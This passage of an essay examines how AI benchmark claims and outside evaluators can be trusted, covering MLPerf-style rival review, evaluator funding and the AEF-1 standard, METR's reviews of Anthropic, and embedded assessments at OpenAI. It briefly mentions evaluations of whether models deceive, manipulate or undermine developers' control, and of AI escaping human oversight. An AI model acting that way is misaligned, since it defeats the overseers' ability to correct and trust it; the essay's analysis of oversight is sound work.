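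AI developers can also tailor a product to a test. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that companies train their models on examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems. This would be harder to prove than Intel's trick. An engineer can compare the instructions a compiler produces for different programs, but a reviewer who sees only a model's answers can't tell which training examples produced them.

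### Rivals who read each other's code

The MLPerf benchmarks measure how quickly AI hardware systems can train or run particular models. MLPerf goes further than SPEC in letting competitors inspect each other's work. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD submit their results, code and logs by a common deadline, then have several weeks to examine each other's submissions and raise objections. A company may have to fix or withdraw a result. MLPerf publishes the remaining results together on a fixed date, and companies may not advertise them until then.

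Submitters to the training benchmark can borrow some of each other's settings during the review. If Nvidia finds a setting that lets a model learn in fewer steps, a competitor may adopt it and rerun its own test. This reduces the advantage from a clever setup and makes it easier to see which hardware is faster. AI companies could similarly borrow each other's prompts or scaffolds, though many would be reluctant to share a scaffold they sell as part of a product.

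MLPerf doesn't prevent selective reporting, because companies can choose which of its benchmarks to enter. But its list of tests is short and public, so customers may notice when a company skips one.

### When a competitor makes a good reviewer

Competitors have advantages that a journal's referees usually lack. Competitors know the usual tricks, often because they have considered using them, and they may have the engineers and equipment to repeat a test. They also lose sales if a rival's false result stands, whereas the referees who missed most of the errors planted in medical manuscripts had little to gain from finding more.

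When a company has several rivals, each gets only part of the benefit of exposing its exaggerated score. Suppose the score costs ten rivals a total of $1 million in sales, shared equally, and a thorough inspection costs $150,000. The inspection would be worth the money to the group, but each rival would recover only $100,000 and might prefer to let another do the work. A single rival that had lost the whole $1 million would easily recover the cost.

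When a market has only two or three companies, they can more easily avoid challenging each other's results, even without an explicit agreement. If every company runs its tests in the same flattering way, none has much reason to object, and complaining could lead others to examine its own results more closely. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that benchmark makers could also collude with model makers. Competitors would be more likely to object to that, provided they knew about it.

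Newcomers are at a disadvantage too. A small company may not be able to spare engineers to prepare a submission, answer objections and inspect everyone else's work. Established companies also write most of the rules and could choose tests that suit their own products. Branford and Kraft worry that existing benchmarks already concentrate prestige and influence in well-funded laboratories. A review run by those laboratories might do the same unless outsiders had a vote.

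Even well-motivated rivals can't find every problem in a company's benchmark results. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that its team had used different models for different benchmarks. A rival without Meta's logs could not have checked whether every score came from the same model.

### A proposal for supervised exams

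Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system that would treat AI benchmarks like university entrance exams. A network of reviewers would write secret questions and test every model under the same conditions. Before a test, each reviewer would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, so that anyone could check that nobody had changed them once they became public. The network would replace some questions in every round and disqualify a company if its model had been exposed to the questions in advance. Reviewers who did poor work would lose influence.

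A company would pay only for the computing, which would help small developers. Reviewers would also look for biased questions. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that can each solve half of all problems. If a test includes only problems that the first model can solve and the second can't, the first will score 100% and the second zero. They say that Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, unfairly penalised five models because its makers kept only questions that all five had failed.

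PeerBench is a prototype, so it is too early to say whether it would work. Companies with closed models would have to hand over a copy of the model or let the questions pass through their own servers, where an employee could read them after the first test. New questions would limit the damage, but good ones are expensive, as FrontierMath shows.

### Four differences between the cases

| | Who chose the reviewers? | What could they inspect? | Did review come before the marketing? | What happened when someone found a fault? |
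|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 in *Nature* | The journal's editors | The paper and the downloadable model, but not the full training data | No, the paper appeared eight months later | DeepSeek revised the paper |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Nobody; Epoch AI ran its own test | The version on sale | No, the test came four months later | Epoch AI published a lower score |
| TPC | The seller, from a certified list | The equipment, prices and test procedure | Yes | The TPC can withdraw the result |
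| SPEC | The consortium, from its members | The results and settings | Yes, for results that SPEC publishes | SPEC marked the old results and refused new ones |
| MLPerf | All the companies that submit results | Code and logs | Yes | The company fixes or withdraws its result |

*Nature*'s referees were the most independent of the seller, but they became involved late and couldn't see all the data. MLPerf's reviewers have an interest in the outcome, but they can inspect the code before anyone advertises a score. For a benchmark result, that access probably matters more than neutrality, as long as several competitors take part and a neutral body settles their disputes.

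Hardware companies accept these rules partly because customers expect results from SPEC or MLPerf and may distrust a company that avoids them. No benchmark of AI capabilities has that position yet. OpenAI could announce o3's score from its own test and get worldwide attention the same day, so it had little reason to wait for a committee to review it.

An AI company could fit a two-week review like SPEC's in before a launch, so timing need not be the main obstacle. The review takes about as long as the lightest round of testing at Britain's AI Security Institute. But the company would have to settle on the final model and test setup two weeks early, when many companies are still changing both.

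## What makes a third-party evaluator credible

Close outside scrutiny of AI companies' capability evaluations depends mostly on a few specialist evaluators, because the companies have no system like the one in computer hardware, where competitors can check each other's benchmark results. When deciding how far to trust an evaluator, it helps to know who pays it, who chose it, what it could see, who controlled its report, and whether the company could drop it next time.

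### Who pays

METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. But it accepts a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which saves it money because testing AI agents on long tasks takes a lot of computing.

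Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts donations from AI companies' employees and publishes their share of its revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors put no restrictions on the money, and none of it came from the companies themselves. Even so, Transluce would lose almost a third of its revenue if Anthropic's employees stopped giving.

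The combined 38% may also leave out some donors with a stake in AI companies, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier and kept their shares would not count.

Other evaluators charge the companies. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models might deceive their developers, describes its terms in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks for the market rate, never lets its fee depend on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. These terms remove the reward for any particular finding, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract. In finance, Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began charging bond issuers, at least where it had the most to gain from pleasing them.

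Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture raises a similar concern on a much larger scale. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in those clients trusting the models.

It is hard to tell whether any of this money has affected a finding. The Cochrane review could compare funded and independent research across thousands of drug trials, but evaluators have carried out only a handful of assessments with deep access to AI companies.

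### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1. Under clause 2.2, the company that provides an AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest.

Clause 2.4 of the standard requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. One question on the standard's checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the AI company or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any stake that a competitor owns in it. An evaluator with many ties to the industry can therefore still meet the standard if it discloses them.

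Some evaluators have already adopted AEF-1. METR completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members appear independent but are not, because of their donors and their staff's past jobs. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same funding and staffing ties around the oil companies BP and Shell. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew its full details would trust the assessment materially less.

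People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Five days after the first post, Bak-Coleman published a detailed critique of the standard.

The main complaint is that the question about employment covers only people who work for the evaluator and the AI company at the same time. A researcher who has just left the company, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Another consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. A third was discussing a job with Anthropic while taking part in METR's November 2026 assessment of the company.

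This is a serious gap, and the Forum could easily fix it by adding a look-back period and a question about job talks. However, the third example cites the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the job talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. Disclosure also doesn't settle whether the person in those talks should have worked on the assessment.

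AEF-1 also prevents a company from controlling its own evaluator but does not expressly prevent a competitor from doing so. OpenAI could control the evaluator testing Anthropic without breaking clause 2.2. Bak-Coleman prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which count ties to the makers of competing products as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

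Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, is an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a report by The Information that OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. But an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has much the same conflict of interest as a researcher with a job offer from the company whose product they study, with far more money at stake.

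Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it with money from a charity run by the company's main investor, who is his father. No question on the checklist would specifically reveal these ties.

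Donors with shares in AI companies don't necessarily want favourable findings. Many of the charities that fund evaluators worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might be more interested in an alarming report than a reassuring one. That could also bias an evaluation, but towards finding a model dangerous. In capability evaluations, this bias might even suit the company, because customers who read that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is powerful.

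### Who chooses the evaluator

In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest under a reform that stopped factories from choosing or paying them. AI companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic picked METR, Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, while OpenAI picked Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says developers may engage outside assessors at the times and to the depth most likely to produce meaningful results.

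Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each member of the assessment team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible when outsiders will see a company's secrets, but OpenAI could also use its approval power to exclude a researcher who has criticised it.

Assigning evaluators by lottery would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because so few groups have the necessary skills. METR works with both companies, and its website lists only about 25 technical staff. If a regulator drew names from a pool of four or five evaluators, each company would still get the same ones repeatedly, but it could not avoid the toughest one.

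The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposes another partial remedy. In it, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations ask every leading AI company to take in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. A company would then find it harder to benefit from choosing one lenient evaluator, unless it chose all of them for their leniency.

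### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to peer review by people who can see unpublished evidence. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a pilot in 2025, METR saw an internal review by Anthropic's staff, sample data from tests of the Claude 4 models, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions but could not publish the answers. For the next review, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the report.

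A third review, in spring 2026, found a mistake that a reader of the public documents could not have found. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

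METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. The title and wording may also have encouraged low answers. Five of the 16 employees first gave some other answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant.

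The system card for Opus 4.6 had mentioned the five employees. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic could say only that 15 of the 16 had put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the report, so it removed the point from an updated version of its review. Journal referees and authors work in much the same way, but referees seldom get to see the questionnaire and ask about individual answers.

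METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown it. METR relied partly on its own tests of the model. It also noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. A reviewer who had to decide before the launch would not have had that evidence from public use.

The review took 52 days from its official start to the final drafts, a week longer than PNAS took on average to decide on a paper in 2020. It didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

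### What Anthropic withheld

METR had much wider access between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and could question researchers about them. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

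The private evidence showed that one of Anthropic's public statements left out something important. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

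Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, and a peer reviewer would have had no reason to object. But many readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.5 or less. Only someone with the private figures could tell them how close to 2 the estimate was.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

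Readers can't check much of the evidence behind this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

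McCandlish's concern is reasonable, since a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors. But when most of the evidence for a conclusion is removed, readers have to rely on the reputation of whoever issued it, as they do with a certifier's pass/fail label. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, information that most certifiers' customers never get.

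METR disagreed in part with Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Even full access wouldn't settle every such disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, warned that talk of "auditing" AI companies was ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Advertised benchmark scores should be much easier to audit. An auditor with the logs could compare a launch post with a list of every test the company had run, without having to judge how dangerous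 the model was.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The evaluators' open letter appeared a few days later. Its signatories wanted access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, full control over their own reports and protection from retaliation. They accepted that companies could redact sensitive information, but only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security and customers' privacy.

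Anthropic had started giving METR access to its internal tools by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. However, Anthropic can require redactions in categories it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

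Under the rules for the spring review, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing anything, but it didn't use that power or ask for any redactions. Giving up the veto was an improvement, but Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment. The right to redact may therefore matter more in practice than the right to veto, which a company would find embarrassing to use.

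OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives narrower access. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for signs of misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the internal tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

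Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask OpenAI for more, and it will report which requests OpenAI declines. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in one of those models, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

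The rules on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff are also restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised OpenAI for not giving any of the evaluators access to Slack, where its staff discuss their work.

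Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule makes some sense because employees may be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI find out what they have said, which may discourage them from speaking freely. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so in its report and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

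OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

| What the open letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot programme |
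|---|---|---|
| Access like that of a senior employee | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed models, records and staff |
| Several evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Editorial control | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce and Apollo control their reports, within OpenAI's limits on what they can publish |
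| Narrow, temporary redactions | Anthropic decides what fits its categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Protection from retaliation | Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support evaluators | Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The OpenAI assessments focus on whether models behave safely and whether the company's safeguards work. Those questions are more important than whether a model beat its rival by two points on a coding test, but this focus means that even evaluators working inside the company may never check the benchmark chart in its launch post. To check it, they would need a separate instruction and the logs of the benchmark runs that the company decided not to publish.

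### Whether the company can drop the evaluator

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't agreed on the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report on OpenAI while negotiating the second with the company. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this kind of pressure. A checklist can record that an evaluator hopes to work with a company again, but this does little to distinguish between evaluators because almost all of them hope to.

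*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and quotes METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

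Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. METR has no comparable legal right to stay at Anthropic.

METR's record so far gives some reason for optimism. In April 2026, it told Anthropic that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic does not appear to have punished METR for this criticism. It gave METR more access in August and brought METR staff into its office in October. However, METR had agreed with the company that the risk was very low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a report that one of its most profitable models was too dangerous to sell.

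The open letter's signatories want funding that would continue after an unflattering report and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. METR takes no money from AI companies, so guaranteed access would be more useful to it than guaranteed funding. Apollo would need both. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

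### Government institutes and ranking firms

Government evaluators don't need a company's money, but they usually need its cooperation to test a model before release. Anthropic describes its work with the American and British institutes as voluntary. The two institutes tested Anthropic's systems at various stages of development and contributed national security expertise that few private evaluators have. A company could withdraw from such an arrangement, though it might hesitate to offend a government that regulates it and buys its products.

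Governments also have interests. They may want their country's AI companies to succeed, or want foreign rivals to look weak, as The Decoder suspected when CAISI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are also among the few customers for some skills that private evaluators offer. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with governments as well as companies.

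An international network of these institutes has agreed its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators, according to Britain's institute, AISI. Common methods would make evaluators' results easier to compare. They could also help expose a lenient evaluator, because anyone could see where its methods differed from the usual ones.

Commercial ranking firms, by contrast, can't lose access to a model on sale as long as they can buy it like other customers. They also test what launch posts advertise, so they are probably a more useful check on ordinary benchmark scores than embedded evaluators. But they can't see tests that a company ran and didn't report.

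The heads of two firms that rank AI models, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, signed the evaluators' open letter in a personal capacity. The letter's rule that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies could be awkward for a ranking firm with AI companies as customers. The rule wouldn't apply to a firm that only tests public models. Even so, a reader comparing two models would want to know whether either developer was a major customer of the firm that ranked them.

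### What the law requires

Outside evaluators have access to Anthropic and OpenAI largely because the companies chose to grant it. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its new programme fulfils its own commitments under the accord. Such a pledge lets a company decide which evaluators it works with and how much they see.

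The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but they can run the tests themselves. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the law agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in detail. Companies have often given outside evaluators little time and limited information.

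Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and fine companies that break the rules, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Unlike METR and Transluce, the Commission has a right to inspect models whether or not the company agrees.

American state law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

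A proposal from January 2026 would turn these loose arrangements into something more like financial auditing. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and check a company's safety and security claims against common standards. The proposal's four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, readers could see how thorough an audit had been, which they can't learn from the words "independently evaluated".

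In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law that would require leading AI companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. It would also let the government block risky training. Such a law could stop companies from dropping evaluators who criticize them, provided that someone other than the company appointed the evaluators. But the law would address dangerous models, and a company could comply fully and still leave its worst benchmark scores out of a launch post.
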